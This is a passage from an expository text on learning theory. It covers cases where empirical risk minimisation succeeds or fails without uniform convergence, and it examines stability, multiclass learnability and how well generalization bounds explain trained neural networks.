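This term is smallest when every coordinate of h is 1. If a coordinate is hidden in the whole sample, no other term affects the choice of that coordinate, so without the limit on length the minimiser would set it to 1 and have length at least 1. By convexity, the minimiser within the limit then has length exactly 1. Any vector of length 1 has a true error of at least 1/2 in this problem, whereas h = 0 has a true error of 0.01. ERM therefore fails at every sample size, and because the minimiser is unique, no rule for choosing among minimisers would help.

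### A problem that ERM solves without uniform convergence

If we replace the small term with (λ/2)|h|², where |h| is the length of h and λ is a positive number, ERM succeeds whatever the distribution of x and the masks. A function with such a term is strongly convex, so it rises at least quadratically away from its minimum.

Let L be the steepest slope of the loss, and suppose that replacing one example moves the minimiser of the sample error by a distance r. By strong convexity, the old sample error at the new minimiser is at least λr²/2 above its minimum. The gap is also at most 2Lr/m, because only one of the m losses has changed. Hence r is at most 4L/(λm), and the loss on any example changes by at most 4L²/(λm). The same quantity bounds how far ERM's expected true error exceeds the best possible. For λ = 1 the slope is at most 2, so 320 examples keep the expected excess to at most 0.05,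 even in infinitely many dimensions.

Uniform convergence still fails. If coordinate j is hidden throughout the sample, the true error of the hypothesis t·e_j exceeds its sample error by t/2. For t = 1 this gap is 1/2 at every sample size. Restricting the class to hypotheses close to the best one doesn't help, because for any fixed t > 0, however small, the gap stays at t/2 as the sample grows.

ERM is also not strictly consistent here. With λ = 1/2, the hypothesis 0.4·e_j has a true error of 0.24 and a sample error of 0.04, so the lowest sample error among hypotheses with true error at least 0.2 never exceeds 0.04. Vapnik's theorem is correct, but strict consistency excludes problems that are far from trivial.

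The same term also makes the original problem learnable. The learner minimises the sample error plus (λ/2)|h|², a method called regularisation, and reduces λ as the sample grows. For a convex loss with slope at most 1, the expected excess is at most

λ/2 + 4(1 + λ)²/(λm)

With λ = √(8/m), about 3,520 examples bring this down to 0.05, in any number of dimensions.

Regularisation often replaces a limit on the length of h, as in the norm bounds for linear predictors, where the limit gives uniform convergence. Here a limit would be useless, because the right one depends on the distribution, which the learner doesn't know in advance. If x is always 0, the limit must shrink to 0, but if x is always e_1 and its first coordinate is always visible, the limit must approach 1.

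### Stability

The argument for regularised ERM uses only the fact that the algorithm's output changes little when one example changes, so it requires no comparison of hypotheses across the class. This idea goes back at least to Rogers and Wagner (1978), who applied it to nearest-neighbour rules, whose implicit hypothesis class is too rich for uniform convergence.

Let S^(i) be the sample S with its i-th example replaced, and let A(S) be the hypothesis that a learning rule A returns. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call the rule stable if there is a bound ε(m), tending to 0, such that for every sample, every choice of replacements and every example z,

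the average over i of |ℓ(A(S^(i)), z) − ℓ(A(S), z)| ≤ ε(m)

If a learning rule A is stable, the sample error of its output is, on average, not much lower than the true error. Let S^(i) be the sample S with z_i replaced by a fresh example z′_i. Since z_i and z′_i come from the same distribution, the expected loss of A(S) on z_i equals the expected loss of A(S^(i)) on z′_i. The expected true error of A(S) therefore exceeds its expected sample error by the average amount that the loss at z′_i falls when z′_i replaces z_i in the sample, which is at most ε(m). If the rule also comes close to the lowest sample error, its expected true error is close to the best in the class.

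Their main theorem is that a problem is learnable if and only if it has a stable rule that is an asymptotic empirical risk minimiser. To prove the "only if" part, they take any successful learner and make it stable by running it on only √m of the m examples. With 10,000 examples it uses 100, so replacing any of the other 9,900 changes nothing, and the average change in loss is at most 0.01 for losses between 0 and 1. The unused examples also serve as a held-out test set, so the sample error of the output is close to its true error.

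It remains to show that this output nearly minimises the sample error. A successful learner works for every distribution, including the uniform distribution over the sample. So when trained on a small random part of the sample, it returns a hypothesis whose error on the whole sample is close to the lowest possible. That part is also a sample from D, so the same hypothesis has a true error close to the best in the class. Its sample error and true error are close, so the lowest sample error is close to the lowest true error. Any output whose true error is nearly optimal and whose sample error is close to its true error therefore nearly minimises the sample error.

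For exact ERM, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, in *Learnability and Stability in the General Learning Setting*, prove a matching result with a different measure of stability. ERM succeeds on all distributions if and only if deleting a training example changes the loss on that example only slightly, on average. The merchant's memorising rule fails this test. If the merchant deletes a seed that doesn't sprout, the rule predicts "sprouts" for it, so the average change is 1/2.

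The theorem concerns the existence of a rule, and other rules that work need not have the same properties. Let the hypotheses be the finite subsets of the interval from 0 to 1, with loss 1 if the subset contains z and 0 otherwise. The empty set always has loss 0. Consider a learner that returns the empty set if some value occurs twice in the sample, and the set of sampled points otherwise. Under a continuous distribution it returns the sampled points, whose sample error is 1 and whose true error is 0. It also succeeds under every other distribution, because a large sample that covers much of the probability almost always contains a repeat, and the learner then returns the empty set. Yet the learner is neither stable nor a near-minimiser of sample error.

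Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also describe a single algorithm that learns every learnable problem, if it is allowed to randomise its output. It searches all possible learning rules for the one with the smallest sum of worst-case excess sample error and worst-case sensitivity to one example. The search is far too large to carry out, and they leave open whether a practical version exists.

### How much data ERM needs in convex problems

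In the masked problem, the number of coordinates must be exponential in the sample size for ERM to fail. Feldman (2016), in *Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, showed that six dimensions per example are enough. In 6,000 dimensions there are 2^1,000 vectors of length 1 such that the inner product of any two is at most 1/2. For each example, a fair coin decides separately for each of these vectors whether it is "active", and the loss is

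the larger of 1/2 and the highest value of w·h over the active vectors w

At one of the special vectors, the loss is 1 if that vector is active and 1/2 otherwise, so its true error is 3/4. The best true error is 1/2, at h = 0. After 1,000 examples, each special vector has a 2^(−1,000) chance of never having been active, and there are 2^1,000 of them. With probability at least 63 per cent, at least one has never been active. Its sample error is then 1/2, and ERM may return it. Regularised ERM has an expected excess error below 0.1 with the same number of examples.

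Feldman shows that the failure persists for smooth losses and under a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates. If the losses lie between 0 and 1 but may be arbitrarily steep, ERM can fail in two dimensions. Place k points around the edge of a disc, and let each example's loss have a narrow ridge of height 1 at each point with probability 1/2. If k is much larger than 2^m, some point has probably had no ridge in m examples. That point has sample error 0 but true error 1/2. Other algorithms solve this problem using on the order of 1/ε² examples, up to logarithmic factors.

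*Sample Complexity of Stochastic Optimization with Integer Variables* (2026) notes that uniform convergence always needs at least as many examples as ERM, which needs at least as many as the best algorithm. For convex losses with bounded slope on a ball, all three sample sizes differ. Feldman proved that uniform convergence needs on the order of d/ε² examples in d dimensions, and *The Sample Complexity Of ERMs In Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2023) showed that ERM needs fewer. The table ignores constants and logarithms.

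| Goal | Order of the sample size | For d = 10,000 and ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform convergence | d/ε² | 4,000,000 |
| Success of every ERM rule | d/ε + 1/ε² | 200,400 |
| Success of the best algorithm | 1/ε² | 400 |

In Feldman's construction, the ERM rule that always returns h = 0 succeeds. He asked whether ERM could fail with a unique minimiser in a dimension linear in the sample size m. *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Burla and Livni, 2026) shows that it can. The paper constructs a problem in 6m dimensions where, with probability at least 1/2, every hypothesis whose sample error is within about m^(−3/2) of the minimum has a true error well above the best.

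For 10,000 examples, m^(−3/2) is one in a million, so in such a problem fitting the data too precisely is harmful. Regularised ERM succeeds because it stops about 1/√m, or 0.01 here, above the lowest sample error. Gradient descent, which repeatedly moves h a small step in the direction that lowers the sample error fastest, also succeeds when it takes m² steps of size m^(−3/2). Burla and Livni prove that gradient descent can fail if the number of steps times the step size reaches the order of m^(3/2). These are worst-case problems, and ERM may do well on typical ones.

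### Many labels

A class can also be learnable without uniform convergence in ordinary classification if the number of labels is unlimited. *Multiclass Learnability and the ERM principle* (Daniely, Sabato and colleagues, 2013) gives an example in which each hypothesis f_A corresponds to a set A of inputs. f_A gives every input in A the label "A", which identifies the whole set, and every other input the label "*". The class contains f_A for every set A that is finite or leaves out only finitely many inputs.

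Suppose some f_A is correct. One example from inside A identifies f_A, so the learner can err only when every example in the sample is labeled "*". On such a sample, a good ERM rule returns the hypothesis for the empty set, which labels everything "*". This hypothesis is wrong only on A, so its error exceeds ε only if A has probability above ε. In that case, the chance that all m examples miss A is at most (1 − ε)^m, so 60 examples suffice for ε = δ = 0.05.

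A bad ERM rule returns the hypothesis for the set of all unsampled inputs, which also fits the "*" labels in the sample perfectly. If the correct label is always "*" and there are a million equally likely inputs, this rule is wrong on at least 99.99 per cent of inputs after 60 examples. The number of inputs has no limit, so no sample size is enough for the bad rule, and uniform convergence fails.

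The graph dimension measures how badly an ERM rule can do. It is the size of the largest set of inputs with a reference labelling such that, for each subset, some hypothesis agrees with the reference on that subset and disagrees with it on the rest of the set. In the example it is infinite. The Natarajan dimension uses two reference labellings that differ at every input, and requires that, for each subset, some hypothesis matches the first labelling on that subset and the second on the rest. In the example it is 1. With k labels, the graph dimension is at most 4.67 log₂ k times the Natarajan dimension, so for any finite number of labels, a class is still learnable exactly when it has the uniform convergence property.

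Daniely and colleagues suggest that a good ERM rule considers few hypotheses for each possible target. For unlimited labels, *A Characterization of Multiclass Learnability* (2022) proved that a finite Natarajan dimension doesn't guarantee learnability, and that a class is learnable if and only if its DS dimension is finite. The DS dimension is the largest number of inputs on which the class produces a finite, non-empty collection of labellings where, for each labelling and each input, another labelling in the collection differs from it only at that input.

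*Is Efficient PAC Learning Possible with an Oracle* (2024) considers algorithms that can access the class only by requesting empirical risk minimisers. For any such algorithm, however many examples and requests it is allowed, there is a class of DS dimension 1 that it fails to learn.

### Replacing the sample average

So far the learner has given up estimating the error of every hypothesis. It can instead estimate them all with something other than the sample average. This can help if the learner knows something about the distribution. It does not help for arbitrary distributions and yes-or-no losses, because the no-free-lunch argument applies to every estimator.

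Devale and colleagues consider a countable class and treat the j-th hypothesis as a coin that lands heads when the hypothesis errs. Each example tosses every coin once, and the learner must estimate every coin's chance of heads to within the same ε. In the earlier example of infinitely many fair, independent coins, the sample average fails, but answering 1/2 for every coin is exactly right.

In general, the learner knows a collection of possible distributions. The collection is estimable if a single estimator's expected largest error over all coins tends to 0 for every distribution in it. The speed may depend on the distribution, so estimability is weaker than the uniform convergence property. Devale and colleagues prove that a collection is estimable if, for each ε, there is a countable list of candidate vectors such that every possible vector of chances is within ε of some candidate at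 every coin.

The estimator goes through the list in order and returns the first candidate that is within ε + √(3 ln m/m) of the sample average for each of the first m coins. By Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, all m averages are within √(3 ln m/m) of their true values with probability at least 1 − 2/m⁵. A bad candidate differs from the truth by more than ε at some coin, so the estimator rejects it once m is large enough to include that coin and make the margin of error small.

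The condition is sufficient but not necessary, as the table of independent coins shows.

| What the learner knows about the chances of heads | Sample average | Best available estimator |
|---|---|---|
| All are 1/2 | fails | answer 1/2 |
| The j-th is within c/√j of 1/2 | fails | search a countable list |
| Each is 0 or 1 | exact after one toss | the sample average |
| Each is 1/3 or 2/3, in any pattern | fails | none works |
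| 2/3 along one branch of an infinite binary tree, 1/3 elsewhere | fails | average the coins along each branch |

No countable list exists for the last three collections, but two of them are estimable. Devale and colleagues leave open which condition is both necessary and sufficient.

They also prove that the union of countably many estimable collections is estimable, which settles a conjecture by Cohen, Kontorovich and Weiss. In the proof, the learner splits the data into halves and runs the first m estimators, one for each collection, on one half. It then compares their answers in pairs. When two answers differ by more than 4ε at some coin, the learner uses that coin's average in the other half to check whether an answer can be kept. With high probability, any answer that survives all its comparisons is within 5ε of the truth. A learner therefore doesn't need to know in advance whether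 the coins are all fair or of a kind that the sample average can handle.

### Nearly independent coordinates

Suppose the merchant records both the moisture and the weight of each seed, and the two are independent. Holzman and colleagues show that the linear VC dimension, which can be smaller than the VC dimension, then determines whether all the errors can be estimated. It is the size of the largest set of points that the class shatters on a single axis-parallel line. Such a line is a set of points that agree on all coordinates but one, such as all seeds of a given weight.

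Their theorem covers all distributions whose coordinates are nearly independent in the following sense. Let P′ be the distribution whose coordinates have the same individual distributions as under P but are independent. A family of distributions is uniformly box-continuous if for every α > 0 there is a β > 0 such that, for every P in the family, any event with probability at least α under P has probability at least β under P′. If the coordinates are already independent, β = α. For mixtures of two distributions on the plane, each with independent coordinates, β = α²/(1 + α), so an event with probability 0.1 under P has probability at least 0.009 under P′. A family of Gaussian pairs qualifies if the correlations stay away from 1 and −1. The condition fails if the coordinates are continuous and always equal, because the diagonal has probability 1 under P and 0 under P′.

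For a fixed, finite number of coordinates, a class has finite linear VC dimension if and only if its probabilities are uniformly estimable over every family of distributions with independent coordinates. The condition is necessary because any distribution on a single axis-parallel line has independent coordinates, since all but one are constant, so the no-free-lunch theorem applies on that line.

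Convex sets in the plane have infinite VC dimension, but each one meets any line in an interval. Their linear VC dimension is therefore 2, and they are uniformly estimable when the coordinates are nearly independent. The uniform distribution on the circle does not contradict this, because its coordinates are not nearly independent. If they were independent with the same marginal distributions, the circle would have probability 0.

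For some classes, the sample average fails even when the coordinates are exactly independent. One example is a square table with a million rows and a million columns, where each event is a permutation, a set of cells with exactly one in every row and column. No permutation contains two cells of the same line (row or column), so the linear VC dimension is 1, while the VC dimension is at least 999,999. If 100 cells are drawn uniformly, then with probability about 99 per cent no two share a row or column, so some permutation contains all of them. That permutation has relative frequency 1 in the sample, but its probability is one in a million.

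If the coordinates are independent, one can combine the 100 sampled rows and 100 sampled columns into a grid of 10,000 cells and estimate an event's probability by the share of cells it contains. A permutation contains at most 100 cells, so its estimate is at most 0.01. This works in general because fixing one coordinate leaves a class of small VC dimension on a line, where the sampled values of the other coordinate give accurate averages. One can therefore replace the true distribution of each coordinate with its sample version, one coordinate at a time, and add up the errors.

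When the coordinates are only nearly independent, the grid cells no longer represent P, so Holzman and colleagues use the grid only to sort events into groups. Part of the sample defines the grid, and two events are in the same group if they contain the same grid cells. With high probability, any two events in a group differ on a set of probability at most ε/2. The estimator picks one representative from each group and measures its frequency in the rest of the sample. The bound for finite classes applies because the choice of representatives doesn't depend on the rest of the sample.

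For d independent coordinates and linear VC dimension g, the required sample size is at most on the order of d²(g + ln(1/δ))/ε². The bound for the nearly independent case is far larger and grows faster than exponentially in d, and it is not known how much of this growth is necessary. Some classes do need more examples as d grows. For example, the class of all subsets of the points with d yes-or-no coordinates has linear VC dimension 2, but estimating the probabilities of all the subsets takes at least on the order of d/ε examples. With infinitely many coordinates, the linear VC dimension no longer determines whether the probabilities in a class can be estimated, and no replacement is known.

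### Choosing a remedy

If a class lacks the property, a practitioner can restrict the distributions, change the estimator or analyse the algorithm. The safest restrictions come from how the data are measured. If the merchant's instrument can display only 1,000 different readings, even the class of all rules is finite, and by the union bound a sample of about 139,400 seeds is enough for ε = δ = 0.05. Assuming that moisture and weight are independent is riskier, because the merchant has to infer this from data or from knowledge of seeds.

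A different estimator needs such an assumption too, but it preserves the main benefit of uniform convergence. If its estimates are accurate for the whole class, the learner can minimise the estimated error instead of the sample error, and the three-line lemma still applies. Devale and colleagues propose this as an alternative to ERM. The estimates may take a lot of computation, since the grid method has to group the whole class.

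Analysing the algorithm requires no assumption about D beyond independent draws, but the guarantee covers only the hypothesis the algorithm returns, and it may hold only on average. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues construct a problem where every ERM rule is stable and succeeds on average, but with probability of order 1/√m returns a hypothesis with an excess error of 1. Reducing this probability to 0.001 by adding data would take on the order of a million examples.

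A standard remedy is to divide the sample into nine parts, train separately on each of the first eight, and use the ninth to choose among the results. By Markov's inequality, the excess of each result is more than e (about 2.7) times its expected value with probability at most 1/e, so this happens to all eight with probability at most 0.0004. Because the ninth part is held out and there are only eight hypotheses to compare, the union bound is enough to analyze the choice.

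## Checking whether a uniform bound says anything about a trained neural network

The guarantees in the earlier sections apply to neural networks whenever the examples are independent draws from one distribution. For a large network, though, a valid bound can be too loose to be of any use. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, list the properties a bound needs if it is to explain why a trained network does well on new data. Four of them are easy to check:

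1. Is the bound below the error of guessing? With ten equally common classes, guessing is wrong 90 per cent of the time, so a bound of 0.95 is no evidence that the network has learned anything.
2. Does the bound fall as the sample grows, at about the rate at which the test error falls?
3. Does the bound rise when random labels replace some of the training labels? The true error then rises, even if the network still fits every training label.
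4. Does the bound cover the trained network itself, or only a modified version, such as a compressed network or one with random noise added to its weights?

Researchers also want a bound to reflect the effects of width and depth. Wider networks often do better in practice, and many published bounds grow exponentially with depth.

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For an image classifier with 1,649,402 parameters trained on its 50,000 training images, the formula for finite classes gives a margin of about 19, at 32 bits per parameter. The bound applies to the trained network, and the margin shrinks like 1/√m, which is close to how test errors often behave. But the margin is far above the 0.9 error rate of random guessing, and it does not depend on the labels.

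### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained this classifier, a small version of the Inception network. With the true labels, it classified every training image correctly and was right on 86 per cent of the test images. They then replaced every training label with a random one and trained again with the same settings. The network again fitted all 50,000 training labels, but was right on only 9.8 per cent of the test images, which is no better than guessing. Training took longer by only a small constant factor. On ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95 per cent of more than a million random labels from 1,000 categories.

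The random-label network has a sample error of 0 and a true error of 0.9. A bound that depends only on the class, the sample size and δ has the same value for true and random labels. Since it must hold for random labels, it must be at least about 0.9 for 50,000 images. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) gives the same argument in reverse. If the networks that training can reach formed a simple class, the gap between sample and true error would be small, so the sample error on random labels would have been high, like the true error.

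Proving a uniform bound for the true labels only does not avoid the problem if the network has enough parameters. Zhang and colleagues also prove that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can produce any labelling of n different points in d dimensions. For 100,000 images of 3,072 numbers each, that is 203,072 parameters. If 50,000 of these images are the training sample and the other 50,000 are a ghost sample, all with their true labels, some network of this size is right on every training image and wrong on every ghost image. Its error rates on the two samples differ by 1, so at least one of them differs from its true error by at least 1/2. The two samples are interchangeable, so the uniform deviation of the training sample is at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2.

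Explicit regularisation does not remove the problem. Zhang and colleagues tried weight decay, which penalises large weights, and data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. Using both raised the test accuracy from 86 to 89 per cent, so the network did reasonably well without them. Weight decay stopped one of their designs from fitting random labels, but not the others. As they randomised a larger share of the labels, the test error rose steadily while the sample error stayed at 0. A bound that explains the test error must therefore depend on the data as well as the architecture.

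### Norm bounds that grow with the sample

Later bounds use the size of the weights that training actually produced. A typical one has the following form, with logarithms left out:

true error ≤ (share of training examples with margin below γ) + C · B d √h / (γ √m) · (product of spectral norms) · (distance term)

The margin of an example is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. B is the maximum length of an input vector, d is the depth of the network and h is its width. The spectral norm of a layer is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch a vector. The distance term measures how far training has moved the weights from their starting values, relative to the spectral norms.

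Nagarajan and Kolter tested such bounds on networks of depth 5 and width 1,024, trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They updated the weights after every example and stopped when 99 per cent of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. As the sample size m grew, the test error fell like m^(−0.43), but the bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68. Using 16 times as much data therefore cuts the test error by about 70 per cent but makes the bounds more than six times as large.

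The growth comes from the weights. The product of the five spectral norms grew like m, and the weights' distance from their starting values grew at least like m^0.4. If all five norms grow equally, each grows like m^0.2, so the distance relative to the norms also grows like m^0.2. Multiplying the product of the norms, this relative distance and the factor 1/√m gives m^(1 + 0.2 − 0.5) = m^0.7, close to the measured rate.

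Other choices of γ did not help much. In a blog post, Locus Lab, Kolter's research group, repeated the test on a small problem with two classes and set γ to the median margin. The bounds still grew with the sample size, though more slowly. Half of the training examples have a margin below the median, so the first term alone is 1/2, the error of random guessing. Nagarajan and Kolter found that the bounds behaved better with larger batches, where each update averages over more examples. The experiment is evidence against these bounds for one way of training, but it does not show that every norm bound must grow.

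### An equally typical sample that the classifier gets wrong

Uniform convergence can give an uninformative bound even for the smallest class that could be of use, which contains only the hypotheses that the algorithm actually returns. Nagarajan and Kolter study this class and let the bound ignore a set of samples with total probability δ. The best possible bound is then the largest gap that any remaining hypothesis has on any remaining sample, for the most favourable choice of the ignored set. They construct a problem in which this bound is nearly 1, although the algorithm almost always returns an excellent classifier.

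The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The signal part of each input is 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m in a few dimensions. The noise part is D independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 32/D, where D is much larger than m. The learner starts with all weights at 0 and takes one gradient step for each of the m examples, which adds y times the input to the weights. Afterwards, the signal weights are 2mu, and the noise weights are the sum of y_i times the noise of the i-th example. The classifier predicts the sign of the weighted sum of the input's coordinates.

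For D = 1,000m, the score of an input multiplied by its correct label is as follows. A positive result means a correct prediction.

| Input | Contribution of the signal | Contribution of the noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fresh input | 4 | 0, give or take 1 | about 4 |
| A training example | 4 | about 32 | about 36 |
| A training example with its noise reversed | 4 | about −32 | about −28 |

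A fresh input has noise unrelated to the weights, so the signal determines the prediction, and the classifier mislabels about 1 input in 25,000. For a training example, the weights contain that example's own noise, whose squared length is about 32, so the noise contributes about +32 toward the correct label. Reversing the noise while keeping the signal and label the same changes this contribution to about −32. The classifier therefore labels every training example correctly but mislabels all of them once their noise is reversed.

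Gaussian noise is symmetric around 0, so the reversed sample is as typical as the original. If the bound ignores a set of samples with probability at most 1/4, the samples whose reversed versions are ignored also have probability at most 1/4, so the bound must cover both the sample S and its reversed version S′ for at least half of all samples. The classifier learned from such an S belongs to the class and typically has a true error of about 0.00004, but its sample error on S′ is 1. Even a bound that covers only the classifiers the algorithm returns is therefore at least 0.9999.

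The usual bound for linear predictors with weight vectors of limited length also fails here. The learned weight vector has length 6√m, so with γ = 36 the bound on the gap is about 1.9 at every sample size. Setting the noise weights to 0 would give a classifier with only a few parameters and a small bound, but the learner did not return that classifier.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a trained neural network. They trained a two-layer network of width 100,000 to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. As the number of training points m grew from about 4,000 to 65,000, the test error fell roughly like 1/√m. They then moved each training point to the other sphere, in the same direction from the centre, and changed its label to match. The network misclassified every moved point, although the moved points have the same distribution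 as the original sample.

### The limits of the theorem

The large gap in this theorem is harmless in practice because the classifier looks worse on the reversed sample than it really is. The theorem applies to two-sided bounds but not to truly one-sided ones. Nagarajan and Kolter reply that existing techniques control the gap in both directions. They show that even PAC-Bayes bounds, which look one-sided, cannot be smaller than the two-sided quantity in their examples.

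The problem in the theorem also changes with the sample size, because D must stay larger than m. If D is fixed, the linear classifiers have a finite VC dimension, and uniform convergence holds once m is large enough. The learner uses no explicit regularisation, and Nagarajan and Kolter allow that uniform convergence might work with weight decay. For deep networks in general, they only conjecture that gradient descent finds a boundary that is simple overall but has many tiny irregularities near the training points.

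Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem covers particular constructed problems, not deep learning as a whole, though some later accounts claim more. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (Leroux, Marcus and Roger, 2026) says the theorem proves that every uniform bound over a fixed set must be vacuous in deep learning, because such sets contain models that memorise noise. But almost every classifier in the theorem's restricted class has a tiny true error, so memorising models are not the reason. That explanation applies to the experiments with random labels.

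### Applying uniform convergence to a surrogate

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accept the failure for the learned hypothesis and apply uniform convergence to a surrogate, a related hypothesis that fits the sample less closely. The expected gap of the learned hypothesis is the sum of three expected values:

- the true error of the learned hypothesis minus that of the surrogate
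- the gap of the surrogate, that is, its true error minus its sample error
- the sample error of the surrogate minus that of the learned hypothesis

Only the surrogate's gap requires uniform convergence. The inputs and the class may change with the sample size, so Negrea and colleagues define a structural Glivenko–Cantelli property, which requires the expected uniform deviation to tend to 0 along such a sequence of problems.

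In one of their examples, the inputs are strings of 100 bits, and the label is 1 if at most 50 of the bits are 1. The learned classifier is wrong only on inputs made by flipping every bit of a training input. After 10,000 examples, its true error is below 10^(−26). But the flipped training inputs, with their correct labels, form an equally typical sample, and the classifier gets essentially all of it wrong. Uniform convergence therefore fails as it does in the linear example.

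The surrogate replaces the first k bits of every training input with fresh random bits for each prediction. It now errs on the opposite of a training input only if all k new bits match the original ones, which has probability 2^(−k). Its average true error is the same as before. The resulting bound on the learned classifier's expected gap is 0.14 with k = 20 and 0.00013 with k = 30, so redrawing 30 of the 100 bits is enough to recover a useful bound.

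The other example is linear regression with more coordinates than examples, where the learner returns the shortest weight vector that fits the noisy labels exactly. The surrogate is the shortest vector that would fit the labels without noise. Negrea and colleagues first claimed a bound under weaker conditions than earlier work, but Alexander Tsigler found an error, and the corrected theorem uses the same conditions as the earlier work. The method can help prove theorems but can't certify a particular model, because computing the surrogate requires knowing the true coefficients.

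### Restricting the class to zero sample error

The classifier in the linear example makes no mistakes on its own sample S, but it is wrong on all of S′. If the bound on S′ covers only hypotheses with zero sample error on S′, it no longer has to cover this classifier. Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, use this restriction to prove a bound for linear regression with squared error, Gaussian inputs and more coordinates than examples. With high probability, every weight vector of length at most B that fits the sample exactly has a true error of at most

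(1 + γ) · B² T / m

where T is the average squared length of an input and γ here is a correction that tends to 0 as m grows.

Fitting noise requires longer weight vectors. Under suitable conditions, the shortest vector that fits the sample has length about |w*| + σ√(m/T), where w* is the true weight vector and σ² is the variance of the noise. Substituting this for B gives

(σ + |w*| √(T/m))²

Although the length grows with the sample, the bound falls to σ², the lowest error any predictor can achieve, as long as T grows more slowly than m. For example, suppose σ² and |w*|² are both 1/2, the coordinate that carries the signal has variance 1, and there are a million examples with T = 10,000. The formula then gives about 0.61, compared with 0.5 for the best predictor and 1 for always predicting 0. The proved correction involves a constant of up to 66, which could add about 18 per cent to the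 0.61.

The exact leading factor matters because even a factor of 2 would leave the bound at 2σ² however much data there was. Earlier results implied a bound of a similar form, but with a large constant. Koehler and colleagues also see an advantage over the surrogate argument, because their bound covers every short weight vector that fits the data, which supports the view that short length is what matters. They prove the bound only for Gaussian inputs and leave other distributions open. They also prove a version for classes other than balls, which gives new results for predictors that minimise the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

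### Classes that depend on the sample

Another approach is to let the class itself depend on the sample. Leroux and colleagues survey bounds over the set of weights that a training run visits. Most of these bounds have the form

gap ≤ constant × √((complexity of the set + information term + ln(1/δ)) / m)

The complexity can be a covering number, a fractal dimension or a measure of how tightly the successive weight vectors cluster. The information term measures how strongly the set depends on the sample. It is necessary because a set containing only the final network has almost no complexity, even if that network has memorised random labels, so the information term has to account for the whole gap.

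Nobody knows how to compute the information term for the usual training algorithms. Newer results instead assume a form of stability, meaning that the visited set changes little when one example changes. The bound is then proportional to the cube root of a stability constant β. If β is 1/m, the bound falls like m^(−0.33), somewhat more slowly than the test errors on MNIST. One of these bounds, which holds only on average over samples, is at least 0.11 for losses between 0 and 1 and 50,000 examples, even when the complexity term is 0. The survey compares the bounds by their assumptions and gives no numerical values for trained networks.

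### PAC-Bayes bounds

A PAC-Bayes bound concerns a hypothesis drawn at random. Before seeing the data, one chooses a probability distribution over the hypotheses, the prior. After seeing the data, one chooses another, the posterior. In a version due to Olivier Catoni, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every posterior at once,

average true error ≤ average sample error + λ(KL + ln(1/δ)) + 1/(8λm)

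The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how far the posterior is from the prior, and λ is a positive number fixed in advance. If the posterior puts all its weight on one hypothesis h, then KL is ln(1/P(h)), and with the best λ the bound becomes the Occam's Razor bound for weighted finite classes.

Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025) prove in *How Good is PAC-Bayes at Explaining Generalisation?* that, for most PAC-Bayes bounds, the best achievable value depends only on how the sample error is distributed among hypotheses drawn from the prior. Such a bound can therefore be lower for true labels than for random ones only if the prior already favours hypotheses that fit the true labels.

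For Catoni's bound to certify an error of 1.5 per cent on 60,000 examples with δ = 0.035, the prior must give a probability of more than 5.3 × 10^(−12) to hypotheses with a sample error below 1.65 per cent. Random guessing on MNIST achieves such an error with probability below 10^(−50,000). Even a prior over classifiers that sort the digits perfectly into 20 groups, and only guess which digit each group shows, would give a probability of about 2 × 10^(−20), which is still too low.

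To compute a PAC-Bayes bound, practitioners often train a network on part of the data, centre the prior on it, and use the rest of the data for the posterior. The prior then contains most of the learning. A simpler option is to use the rest of the data as a test set for the first network. In 13 of 14 published cases that Picard-Weibel and colleagues compared, this test-set bound was better than the PAC-Bayes bound. They conclude that PAC-Bayes bounds of this kind confirm that a network does well without explaining why. When the prior does not depend on the data and favours networks that can be compressed, they argue that the explanation comes from the compression idea and not from the PAC-Bayes argument.

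### Current figures

Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, compare their own bounds with earlier ones. Some of the earlier figures are approximate.

| Data set and error of guessing | What the bound covers | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, about 90% | network with random noise in its weights, 2017 | 2.5% | 17% |
| MNIST | compressed network, 2019 | 1% | 46% |
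| MNIST | network with random noise in its weights, 2021 | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| MNIST | the trained network, 2026 | 0.6% | 2.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 90% | the trained network, by way of a separately trained surrogate, 2026 | 5.8% | 17.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | the trained network, 2026 | 4.3% | 12.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 99% | compressed network, 2022 | not given | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | the trained network, 2026 | 19.4% | 44.6% |

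All of these bounds are below the error of guessing, but the 94.6 per cent for CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, is only just below it. The method can also give a bound worse than guessing. For a plain fully connected network on CIFAR-10, the bound of Göring and colleagues is 95.5 per cent, although the network's test error is 44.6 per cent.

Their bounds for trained networks do not use uniform convergence over a class of networks. They split the training data into five parts, train a network on four and hold out the fifth. A nearest-neighbour rule then gives each image the most common label among the training images that this network represents most similarly. The bound adds the rule's error rate on the held-out part, the rate at which the rule disagrees with this network, and the rate at which this network disagrees with the one trained on all the data. Whenever the final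 network errs, the rule must also err or at least one of the two disagreements must occur. For the best network on CIFAR-10, the measured rates are 5.7, 1.8 and 1.2 per cent, and the allowance for sampling error raises the total to 12.4 per cent.

The separate rates can show where a network goes wrong. Label noise of 10 or 20 per cent raised the error of the nearest-neighbour rule. In another experiment, Göring and colleagues added a penalty that pushed apart the representations of images in the same class. The networks still classified nearly all of the training images correctly, but their test accuracy fell towards chance, and the nearest-neighbour rule also got worse.

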